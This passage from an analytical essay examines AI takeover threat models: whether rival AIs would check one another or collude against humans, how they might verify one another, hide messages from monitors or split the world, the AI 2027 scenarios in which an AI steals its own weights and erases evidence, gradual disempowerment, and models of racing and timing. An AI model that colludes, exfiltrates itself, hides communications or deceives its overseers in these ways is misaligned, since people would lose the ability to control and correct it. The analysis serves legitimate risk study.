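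Drexler thought that concentrating the strongest capabilities in one place could make them easier to control, while dividing them among organisations that need one another's work could make each organisation more open to scrutiny and less able to act alone. He did not say which arrangement he preferred, and he warned that a project with rapidly improving private tools might leave the others behind in any case.

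The best number of projects is probably small but greater than one. A second independent project provides some opposition where there was none, while a tenth adds less and may still bring a careless developer into the race. The projects would also have to be independent in practice, because five companies that use the same security software and train on one another's outputs might provide little more protection than one.

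### Whether rivals unite against a would-be ruler

Many defences of this view assume that AIs will unite against whichever one threatens to rule them. Balance-of-power theory, a well-known theory in international relations, predicts the same of states. It holds that no state dominates a system of several states for long, because the others respond by forming alliances, building up their own forces, and copying the strongest state's weapons and institutions.

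Most of the evidence for this theory comes from modern Europe. The journal article *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) and its companion book, *The Balance of Power in World History* (edited by Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007), test it on earlier and non-European systems.

The book has eight case studies. The ancient ones cover Assyria and its neighbours from 900 to 600 BCE, the Greek city-states and Persia, the rise of Rome, India until 232 BCE, and the warring states of China. The later ones cover the Americas from 1400 to 1800 and East Asia from 1300 to 1900. Kaufman and colleagues report that the outcome "over and over again is hegemony, not balance", where hegemony means one state controls the foreign policy of others.

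They give several reasons why states might fail to unite. Stopping a would-be ruler benefits every state, so each would rather leave the work to the others. A weak state on the border may prefer to submit on good terms rather than be destroyed. States may also struggle to tell which power is the real threat, and an alliance against one may help another to dominate. A clever conqueror can exploit these problems by rewarding some states for staying out while it attacks the rest.

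AIs could face the same difficulties. If one company's AI attacks another's, a third company's AI might stay out, hoping that both are weakened. The attacker could promise the third AI a share of the gains, then turn on it. AIs might also have only days to respond to a threat, whereas ancient kingdoms had decades. But they might be able to share evidence and copy a leader's methods much faster than a kingdom could form an alliance or build an army.

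Modern Europe may have been an exception partly because new powers kept joining the system. Russia and the United States both helped to contain states at its centre. New AI developers could do something similar, but only if AI advances slowly enough for them to catch up.

*W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a Duck of Minerva blog post by a scholar who had reviewed four books on the subject, concludes that the evidence contradicts the stronger versions of the theory. A weaker version might fit the evidence, but only if it separates the ways states resist a rising power from the prediction that they will stop it. Rival AIs could likewise resist an attacker but fail to stop it.

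The historical cases don't show that domination becomes complete or permanent. Kaufman and colleagues count a system as mostly hierarchical when one state dominates most of it, and even the Roman Empire had the Parthians and the German tribes on its borders and eventually fell. An AI takeover has to last, so it is harder to achieve than this kind of hegemony. But an AI that dominated most of the world for even a few years could use the time to disarm everyone else, which no ancient empire managed to do.

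## The view that rival AIs would combine against humans

Countries that fail to unite against a conqueror sometimes join it instead, and AIs might do the same. An AI that stops a rival's takeover leaves humans in control, but it may gain little from this if humans would reject its goals. It may do better to accept if the rival offers it half of everything. AIs that are misaligned with humans and with each other could therefore gain more by dividing the world than by stopping each other from taking over.

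Yudkowsky made this claim in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 points on why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. He thought that if 20 superintelligences with different goals existed alongside humanity, the obvious equilibrium would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". An equilibrium here is an outcome that no participant can improve on by changing only its own behaviour. He also thought that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents could probably behave as a single agent, even if humans had set them against each other.

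### What an AI gains by joining

Suppose humans are about to shut down two misaligned AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Both would prefer to overthrow the humans together and toss a coin for control of the world, since a 50% chance of control is better than none. They would have no reason to cooperate if their goals were exact opposites, because anything good for one would be equally bad for the other. But developers who could set an AI's goals precisely enough to build such a pair could probably have built an aligned AI instead.

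Humans could try to break up a plot by rewarding any AI that reports it. In a hypothetical example, the reward is 2% of the world's resources, a plot that nobody reports always succeeds, and the plotters divide the world equally. Each AI values resources in proportion to their amount. With two AIs, each gets 50% if neither reports the plot, so joining is better for an AI if it thinks the other is more than 4% likely to stay silent. With ten AIs, each share is 10%, so the chance that all nine others stay silent must be more than 20%. If their decisions are independent, each of the nine must be more than about 84% likely to stay silent. With a hundred AIs, each share is 1%, which is less than the reward, so reporting the plot is always better.

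Extra rivals can therefore make a plot less attractive even if all of them are misaligned. This protection disappears if a few AIs are strong enough to take over without the rest. The reward also has to be a credible commitment, a promise that an AI can rely on because whoever made it cannot break it or would lose too much by doing so. However, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that current law leaves humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's best move is to disempower the other.

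Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think that rewards would fail anyway. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the book's online supplement, they imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The children stay in power because the sociopaths are fighting each other, and because the children have a chest of treasure for rewarding informers. This works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

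Proponents of this view expect the danger to be greatest when humans use misaligned AIs to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence. Success would end the misaligned AIs' chances of controlling the universe, so they would search hardest for ways to collude just before the work was finished. This is plausible for AIs that could overpower humans by working together, but for weaker AIs, a reward from humans might be the best outcome available.

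### AIs that reason alike

Even if a plot would benefit all the AIs, they would still have to trust each other. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI alignment, explained two well-known answers to this problem in *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (2023), and added a simpler one of his own.

One argument for this view is that superintelligent AIs would reason alike. In any situation, some action is the most likely to achieve a given set of goals. As AIs get better at finding that action, their methods should become more similar, because they are all trying to predict the same world. Each AI could then predict the others as a person could predict an identical copy of themselves.

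An AI deciding whether to join a plot would know that the others were reasoning the same way. If it decided to join and share the gains honestly, so would they. If it decided to join and cheat, they would cheat too, and all of them would be worse off. So they would all join and share honestly, even without communicating.

Humans can't take part in this coordination because they can't reproduce the AIs' reasoning and the AIs can't predict every human. Ruthenis compares this to police questioning three suspects separately. Two who know each other well may invent the same alibi, while the third, whom they barely know, tells a different story and looks like a liar.

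An AI can predict another's decision without making the same one, just as a general may know exactly how an enemy will respond to an attack and still fight that enemy. The argument therefore requires the AIs to face similar choices as well as reason in similar ways. An AI that its developers trust and one that its developers are about to retrain have different things to lose, so they might decide differently even if both reasoned perfectly.

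One reader of Ruthenis's essay doubted that AIs would get the chance to plot this way. Engineers often build software that handles a single request and keeps no record of it afterwards. An AI that worked like this would have no information about who sent the request or whether anyone was watching, and no spare computing time for imagined negotiations. The reader admitted that this defence was incomplete. It offers less protection against AI agents that work on one project for days and keep notes.

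### AIs that can check each other

The other well-known answer is that AIs could verify each other's promises. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that designs nanotechnology and secretly wants staples, and another that checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify that commitment, it has a good reason to approve them.

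The designer could also hide the code for a new superintelligence inside the design. The checker could see that this AI would divide the universe between the designer and the checker, while the humans would see only an approved design. This is a serious problem for Drexler's plan, in which humans rely on competing AIs to find faults in each other's proposals.

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, also in the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two AIs could inspect each other's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly oversee the building of a third AI that both trust. Humans could not join deals made this way because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. The AIs might then respect each other's property but not humans' property, just as people don't consider a farmer a thief for taking a hen's eggs.

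*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post responding to Yudkowsky's list, describes the ideal version of such a deal. The AIs read each other's code, negotiate terms that give each as much control over the future as it can expect, and adopt a shared utility function. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score, and an AI that has one tries to bring about the outcome with the highest score. Ruthenis describes a successor whose values are a weighted sum of the original AIs' values:

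*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ

Here *U*₁ is the first AI's score for an outcome, and *w*₁ is that AI's weight in the agreement. The original AIs hand over all their resources to the successor, which would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

Taken literally, the formula might not divide the world at all. Suppose a paperclip and a staple use the same amount of steel, and the formula gives paperclips a weight of 0.6 and staples 0.4. The successor would get its highest score by making only paperclips. The AIs would have to write the division into the agreement separately, which superintelligent AIs could presumably do.

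A bigger assumption is that the AIs know how to build their own goals into a successor, which means they would have solved the alignment problem for themselves while humans had not. Any of the AIs could explain the solution to humans, but Ruthenis sees no reason why one would, since it would then have to share the universe with one more party.

The AIs would also need access to each other. Companies guard their weights from competitors, and a company can examine its own AI much more easily than a competitor's AI could examine it. An AI that received a copy of a rival's code would still have to confirm that the rival was running it. Checking each other might therefore be easy after a takeover but difficult beforehand, when the AIs would need to do it to plan one. Ruthenis accepts that each AI might also try to sabotage the successor in its own favour, but replies that humans sometimes agree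 on treaties despite similar temptations and that superintelligent AIs should be able to do the same.

### AIs that negotiate faster than humans

Ruthenis finds both arguments plausible but doesn't think the view depends on either. Powerful people who hate each other often exploit the weak together. Oligarchs do it to a country's poor, and ruthless executives unite against outsiders. He thinks this happens because the powerful can negotiate with each other faster and more often than with the weak. Every meeting is another chance to defend one's interests, so the final agreement favours those who attended the most.

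He illustrates this with a tribe whose land two hostile industrial nations want to colonise. A clever member of the tribe offers each nation help against the other in return for protection. One nation takes the offer seriously, but before replying, it meets its enemy several times about other matters and hints at the offer to gain an advantage. The enemy works out what is going on and makes a better offer, and the two nations reach an agreement at the tribe's expense.

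This argument could apply to AIs that are no cleverer than humans but think much faster. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, describes 300,000 copies of an AI called Agent-4 running at about 50 times human speed. An AI that fast would have about a year of thinking time between weekly meetings with human negotiators.

Humans could try to stop AIs from talking to each other, but Ruthenis points out that AIs might hide messages in ordinary text or computer code. Yudkowsky and Soares note that AIs can already send each other secret messages, even when developers trained them separately. Another AI could look for these messages, but the first one it decoded might persuade it to change sides.

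The history of colonisation supports only part of Ruthenis's argument. A reader objected that the colonial powers mostly fought each other, while local peoples took one side or another. The reader thought the choice of allies had mattered, and noted that the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples had ended up better off by playing both sides, and the reader did not claim that they generally had. Colonised peoples usually lost even though the colonial powers often failed to combine, and humans who relied on rivalry between AIs could lose in the same way.

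### Winning alone, together or without a plan

In later essays, Carlsmith distinguishes an AI that could take over alone from a group of AIs that could take over only by working together. If one AI could take over alone, the goals of the others would hardly matter. If several AIs have to cooperate, each must find willing partners without approaching an AI that would report it. Developers could make this harder by sending their AIs fake invitations to join plots. But as AIs become more capable, smaller groups may be enough, and eventually a single AI may be.

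Many AIs could also seize power at about the same time without agreeing to. Christiano described how this might happen in the second part of his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. Developers reward AIs that appear helpful, and appearing helpful is also a good strategy for an AI that wants influence. Training might therefore produce influence-seeking AIs by accident. They would behave well as long as this brought them more influence, and society would come to depend on them.

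A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster could cause some automated systems to fail, creating unfamiliar conditions that make other systems fail too. An influence-seeking AI may then have more to gain by taking what it can than by cooperating with institutions that might not survive. Many AIs could reach this point together because they are all responding to the same crisis. Similarly, in a bank run, depositors who have never met all withdraw their money because each expects the bank to fail.

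Christiano's argument assumes much less about the AIs than Yudkowsky's does. The AIs don't have to trust each other, read each other's code or be superintelligent, but many of them must have the same fault, and humans must depend on them too heavily to recover. The AIs might also fight each other afterwards, so humans could lose control of the world without any AI gaining lasting control of it.

### Consensus-1

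One of the two endings of *AI 2027* shows how a deal between AIs could work. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, finds evidence that its AI Agent-4 is misaligned but keeps using it because a Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals rather than the company's. By mid-2028, Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computing power and advises much of the American government.

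China's leading AI is misaligned too. By 2029, both countries have large stocks of advanced weapons, and their AIs help them negotiate an apparent peace agreement that is really a settlement between the two AIs. The AIs jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, which inherits goals from both of them and has no concern for humans. The robot economy keeps growing until it needs the land where people live, and in 2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

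In this story, the rivalry between the United States and China never protects humans. It gives each government a reason to keep relying on its own AI, and it leads to both AIs getting weapons and factories. But the story only illustrates the argument and is not evidence for it. The AI Futures Project tried to make the predictions in *AI 2027* accurate, while acknowledging that it depicts only one of many possible futures.

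The same group has since published a scenario with more competitors and a less deadly result. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain, and one of them builds a mostly aligned AI called Elara-3. Agent-4 expects OpenBrain to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal its weights. It then joins forces with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. To prevent betrayal, the two form a single organisation from hundreds of thousands of copies of both. The two AIs are related, because DeepCent built its AI from a stolen copy of an earlier OpenBrain model.

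After Agent-4 spreads its weights around the world, more than a dozen governments start using it, and it gains control of many of their weapons. Even so, Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI, which are both misaligned, estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they offer Elara-3 a deal. DeepCent's AI gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and Elara-3 looks after the remaining 25% for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 would probably win a war, but it accepts because a war would kill many people and humanity might lose everything. The three AIs build a version of Consensus-1 that enforces both a public arms control treaty and their secret agreement.

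Humans survive, but they permanently lose three quarters of space. Kokotajlo commented that the upheaval and treaty felt a bit too fast and optimistic, although similar things happen quite often in the group's tabletop exercises.

### Whether partly aligned AIs would side with humans

Humans do better in the 2026 scenario largely because one of the AIs is on their side. A reader of Ruthenis's essay had already raised the same point as the main objection to his argument. Partly aligned AIs all care about humans to some extent, which gives them an obvious aim to unite around, while completely misaligned AIs have different goals and share only a common enemy. The misaligned AIs might ally in response, but only out of convenience.

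The reader compared this to the Second World War, in which the democracies shared values, while Germany and Japan would probably have fought each other if they had won. Ruthenis admitted that he had not addressed the best version of the optimistic case, though he thought many people believed the version he had attacked. But the democracies won the war with the Soviet Union's help, so an alliance of convenience can be very effective. If such an alliance of AIs defeated humanity and then broke up, humans might not recover.

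The objection is strongest against the arguments that humans would be excluded from negotiations. A partly aligned AI could reason like the other AIs, check their code and keep up with their meetings, so it could bargain on humans' behalf. It might also report a plot without being rewarded for it. If AIs tend to be misaligned together, however, there may be no partly aligned AI to do these things.

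Humans would also have to know which AI to trust. In the 2026 scenario, the American government orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has removed the clearest evidence from its own records and points out everything suspicious Elara-3 has done, so human scientists find the results ambiguous. The government shuts Agent-4 down anyway, but by then its weights are already in China.

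Partly aligned AIs would help less in the kind of collapse Christiano describes, because there would be no plot for them to report. They could keep power grids and hospitals running while other systems failed, but only if they already ran enough of those grids and hospitals.

A partly aligned AI might also accept a deal that humans would refuse. If it cared about people's welfare but not about who governed them, it could agree to a takeover that left them safe and comfortable on Earth.

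## The view that humans lose power even if no system wins

Humans could also lose control without any AI seizing it or making a deal to share it. They might hand over one job after another because AIs do each job faster and better, until humans could no longer take anything back. People who worry about this think that those who focus on which AI will win overlook the danger. Rival AIs that watch for an attacker would not help, because there would be no attack to stop.

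### Companies that trade without people

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Andrew Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which software can do almost all of a company manager's job, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies make deals fastest, so they increasingly trade with one another in materials, construction, property and utilities. Some use robots to build almost anything. Within a few years, these companies form a "production web" that needs no outside supplies and employs hardly anyone.

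At first, few people have a reason to object. Former workers get generous retirement packages and consumers get cheap goods. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, so regulators have no payment records to audit. Lawyers struggle to prove any harm, because under competition law they mainly have to show that consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing something humans don't want, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines can do without, and humans die out.

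Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries do the same or lose influence. Eventually, no government can shut the companies down without fighting a civil war against them and the people who rely on them.

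Every version ends the same way because competition to produce more drives them all. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it makes little difference who walks in front. He calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning it continues even if the participants swap roles or drop out. Aligning or shutting down one company's AI might therefore achieve little, because another company would do the same work.

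The process could also be fast. In one of Critch's stories, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency start covering the Earth with factories after about a year. Three of them divide the planet into sectors to avoid fighting, so none defeats the others. He also describes a "flash war", in which two countries set up systems to retaliate automatically against an attack, and a single false alarm kills everyone.

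Critics have asked why the companies in the production web would stop serving their owners. A loyal AI chief executive could buy the same machines and make the same deals as its competitors, then spend the profits however the shareholders wanted. If the companies don't do this, the critics argue, their AIs are misaligned in the ordinary way, and the story is no reason to look for a new kind of problem.

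Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree. At first, the AI chief executive checks its decisions with the board. These checks slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to skip them, even if the AI warns that its decisions will then be less faithful to what the board wants. Every board would prefer all companies to keep the checks, but a company that kept them alone would be slower than its competitors.

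Much of this disagreement is about how much of a disadvantage a company faces if it keeps humans in charge. The disadvantage may be small if the company only has to spend some money. Suppose two companies start at the same size, and one grows by 20% a year while the other spends a little on human welfare and grows by 19.8%. After 50 years, the second company is still 92% as large as the first. But the disadvantage could be much larger if human oversight slows decisions, because a company that waits a day for human approval may lose most of its deals to one that answers in a minute. Critch's story is therefore more convincing for finance, where speed matters more, than for housebuilding.

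### Bad measures, selection and dependence

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a slower failure, in which AIs could serve people badly without anyone planning it. People can more easily train an AI to pursue a goal they can measure than one they can't. For example, police can measure reported crime more easily than actual crime, and an AI could reduce reported crime by discouraging victims from coming forward. Companies and governments have always used bad measures, and people have often noticed and corrected them. Christiano expected AI to make the problem much worse, because it would speed up progress on measurable goals far more than on other goals.

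In a 2021 interview with AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he said people might be unable to reverse the change because they would have no other way of running things, and because the AIs doing almost all the work would not want to go back and could stop them. In a recorded discussion, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he said the most likely danger was a world in which very few humans understood the most important domains. People in such a world would also find it hard to tell a good measure from a bad one.

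Competition could also change what the AIs are like. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that natural selection happens, even outside biology, wherever individuals differ, each generation resembles the one before, and some variants spread faster than others. AIs meet these conditions if companies adapt them for different purposes, build new ones from old ones, and copy the ones that do best.

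Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, while another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also cheat when nobody is looking. It will tend to earn more, so other companies will copy it. Dishonest AIs could become common this way even if nobody set out to build one. Hendrycks calls such AIs selfish, meaning that their behavior helps them spread at the expense of others, whether or not they intend it to.

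On this argument, having many different AIs could be dangerous. Hendrycks cites a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population adapts faster when its members vary more. Drexler wanted variety because it makes collusion harder, but it also gives selection more differences to act on. Hendrycks describes a hopeful scenario, which he considers very unlikely, where one careful company supplies most of the world's advanced AI.

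But people choose which AIs to copy, at least at first, and they can choose for good behaviour, just as farmers have bred cattle to be much tamer than their wild ancestors. An AI that breaks the law could also cost its owner money in fines and lost customers. Selection would favour honest AIs if people caught cheats often enough, so the argument is strongest where nobody can check what an AI has done. Hendrycks accepts that coordination could prevent selection for bad behaviour, but says the coordination would have to be unprecedented.

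In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that humans could lose control even if every AI followed its instructions. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, so most businesses need human workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even ideologies have needed living followers, which limited how much harm an ideology could do before it died out.

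AI could make people unnecessary in all of these roles. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might resemble an oil state, which can be less responsive to its citizens because it doesn't need their taxes. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so this outcome isn't inevitable. But Norway was already a democracy, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that having the state tax AI companies and pay everyone an income would only move the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would get their income from a government that no longer depended on their taxes. AI companies could also use their profits to influence politics and public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades.

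Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are rich but control a shrinking share of the economy, and a worse one, in which AI businesses outbid humans for land and energy until people struggle to afford necessities. The first could turn into the second with little warning. In a simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has automated every task.

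### Racing to build AI first

Competition can also lead developers to take risks with the AI they build. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, created a mathematical model of a race between *n* teams. Each team has a capability *c*, which is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is

*c* − *s*

The team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. If *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race, but if *μ* is small, a team can gain a lot by taking fewer precautions.

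A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care which team wins, and if *e* is 1, losing to another team is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others choose.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing to another team is worth *s* × *e*. The extra risk matters only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/*n*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. The cost and benefit balance when

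*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by taking risks.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, a leader with an advantage of Δ over the second team chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. At that level, the second team would have to take so much risk to overtake the leader that winning would not be worth it. As Hanson noted, more competitors usually mean a smaller gap between the top two, so the leader takes more risk.

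More teams can reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are many teams. This outweighs the extra pressure to cut corners if skill matters enough. The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* is 0.5.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 1 | Five teams, *μ* = 1 | Two teams, *μ* = 5 | Five teams, *μ* = 5 |
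|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

AI companies are probably closest to the last row, because they publish test results and customers compare their models. If so, another competitor would make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge, which conflicts with the argument for keeping several projects so that they can check one another. But their model includes only one race, with no regulators and no chance to learn from smaller failures.

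In the model, a leader can be careful only if it is far enough ahead. Anthropic's conduct in February 2026 fits this well. The company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's conduct in September fits less well. According to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the company shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, despite strong competition, after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. So competition doesn't always overcome caution. However, OpenAI may have had selfish reasons to wait, because a model that exceeds its authority could harm the company's own customers and reputation.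 It might be less cautious if it thought a delay would let a competitor win for good.

Countries might also race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking. People who favour racing tend to see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country is better off racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against this in *Against racing to AGI*. They say that racing makes catastrophes more likely, including for the winner, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the loser anyway. Each country could then be better off if both held back than if it raced alone. They accept that racing may make sense against an opponent certain to race, but think cooperation and deterrence can change what the opponent does.

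### Warnings, reforms and revolts

If people had aligned AI advisers, the advisers could warn them that they were losing control and suggest what to do. This would help most with dangers people had failed to notice, and less if everyone understood the problem but anyone who acted alone would lose out.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes an imagined case in which three AI booking services make fake restaurant reservations to keep tables available for their users. The restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking. Fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables, and hundreds of people can't eat out, even though every AI has done its job. An AI adviser could explain this to its user, but a user who gave up fake reservations alone would only be less likely to get a table. To fix the problem, the advisers would have to help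 people make and enforce an agreement, which aligned AIs might be good at.

Institutions can also change the rules, as financial regulators have repeatedly done in response to automated trading. But Trivedi and colleagues note that developers can update an AI in days, while organisations and laws take months or years to change. Institutions therefore have a much better chance of keeping up if AI transforms the economy over decades than if it does so in a few years.

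In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) doubts that people would quietly accept a gradual loss of power. He criticises Kulveit and colleagues for describing feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. Workers have resisted machines before. English textile workers known as Luddites smashed them in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Many workers threatened by AI are highly skilled, so they may be better at organising. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost their jobs or independence because of it.

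He also expects countries to take different paths. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls how companies use it. Fear of advanced AI could cause enough upheaval to redirect its development before it arrives, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

Jedlička is probably right that people would resist, but they might not succeed. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect on the spread of machinery, and he acknowledges that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order. Strikes work only while employers need workers. If wages rise before they collapse, people will have little reason to resist while they still have the power to do so. By the time they are desperate, the government may have automated police that can stop a revolt before it spreads.

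Differences between countries offer more protection, because people who lost power in one country might keep it in another. But a country that kept humans in charge would have to withstand economic and military pressure from those that didn't. In Critch's version with automated banks, the stricter countries fail to withstand that pressure.

### How this changes the odds

Let *t* be the chance that an AI or a coalition wins, and let *g* be the chance that humans lose control if nobody does. If any win means that humans lose control, the total risk is

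*t* + (1 − *t*) × *g*

Suppose *t* is 20% and *g* is 10%, for a total of 28%. If more rivals reduce *t* to 5% and *g* stays the same, the total falls to 14.5%. But rivals also put pressure on companies and governments to hand decisions to AI. If this raises *g* to 20%, the total is 24%, so the chance that humans lose control has fallen by only a seventh even though the chance that a system wins has fallen by three quarters.

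These numbers are invented, and nobody has a good estimate of *g*. The case for a high value rests mostly on stories, historical comparisons and simple models. Still, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat a gradual loss of control to aligned AIs as a separate risk from a misaligned takeover, because the two depend on different assumptions. So evidence that rivals can stop an attacker is little reason to think *g* is low. Adding competitors might reduce *t* but raise *g*, whereas an agreement between companies or countries to slow down could reduce both if they kept to it.

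## How long leads last and whether they are enough to win

A lead is decisive only if it lasts long enough for the leader to disable its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a mathematical model around the comparison between how long a lead lasts and how long disabling rivals takes. Companies' release dates give a rough idea of how long leads last now, though automated AI research could change that.

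### Lag, attack and defence

The model starts with two AIs that both want power. Each goes through a takeoff, which here means the time from its creation until it is pursuing its own goals and can plan an attack or a defence. An attack permanently disables a rival that has no defence in place, and a finished defence stops every attack. Four lengths of time matter:

- *T*, the length of the takeoff, which is the same for both AIs
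- *L*, the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's
- *A*, the time the leader needs to plan and carry out an attack
- *D*, the time the follower needs to plan and set up a defence

Count the days from the start of the leader's takeoff. Its attack comes on day *T* + *A*. The follower starts *L* days later, so its defence is ready on day *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins if its attack comes first:

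*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*

The takeoff time is on both sides, so it cancels out:

*A* < *L* + *D*

If an attack takes exactly as long as a defence, a one-day lead is enough to win, because the follower has to make up for its late start.

The length of the takeoff makes no difference to who wins, but only if the leader and the follower take equally long. This is surprising, given how much people argue about fast and slow takeoffs. Suppose the follower starts its takeoff 10 days after the leader, an attack takes 15 days, and a defence takes 10. If their takeoffs are equally long, the defence is ready 20 days after the leader's takeoff ends, which is too late to stop the attack. If the follower's takeoff is 10 days shorter, perhaps because it copies published methods, the defence is ready after 10 days and the leader loses. An aligned follower might instead be slower, because making an AI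 safe may make it less capable.

The model also assumes that only timing decides the result. Bostrom imagined a project that takes nine months to get from human level to crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. If it starts six months before its nearest competitor, it reaches strong superintelligence three months before the competitor reaches crossover, which Bostrom thought would give it a decisive strategic advantage. In the model, this gap in capability makes no difference because a finished defence works against an attacker of any ability. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the shape of the takeoff would matter again if a more capable attacker had a better chance of success.

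Speed can matter even in the simple model. Suppose an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes 10 and the lag is 10. The leader fails, because 30 is more than 20. Now suppose both AIs work five times as fast, but the follower still starts 10 days late. The attack takes 6 days and the defence takes 2, so the leader wins, because 6 is less than 12. If both AIs work *k* times as fast and the lag stays the same, the leader wins when

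*A* − *D* < *k* × *L*

The right-hand side is the lag measured in work instead of days. In this example, the leader wins at any speed more than twice the original. But if the lag also shrinks to a fifth of its length, the leader still fails, because 6 is more than 4.

Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein show how to turn rough beliefs about them into a probability. Suppose someone expects the lag to last months, attacks and defences to take days, and a defence to take about half as long as an attack. They might assign these probabilities to the six possible orderings.

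| Order, longest first | Probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

If the attack isn't the longest of the three, it is shorter than at least one of the others, so it is also shorter than the lag and the defence combined. The leader therefore wins in the first four rows, which add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, because the leader also wins in the last two rows if the lag and the defence add up to more than the attack.

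A more precise method treats each time as a random draw from a bell curve. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two examples, shown here in days with standard deviations in brackets.

| Lag | Attack | Defence | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | about 1 |
| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | about 0.003 |

In the second row, the lag and the defence together average 18 days, 12 fewer than the attack takes. If the three times are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is √(3² + 3² + 1²), or about 4.4 days. To win, the leader needs the difference to be at least about 2.75 standard deviations better than average, which has a probability of about 0.3%.

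Both examples assume far more precise knowledge than anyone has. If the standard deviations of the lag and the attack in the second row were 9 days instead of 3, the leader's chance would be about 17%. The model is more useful for showing which times matter than for predicting who will win.

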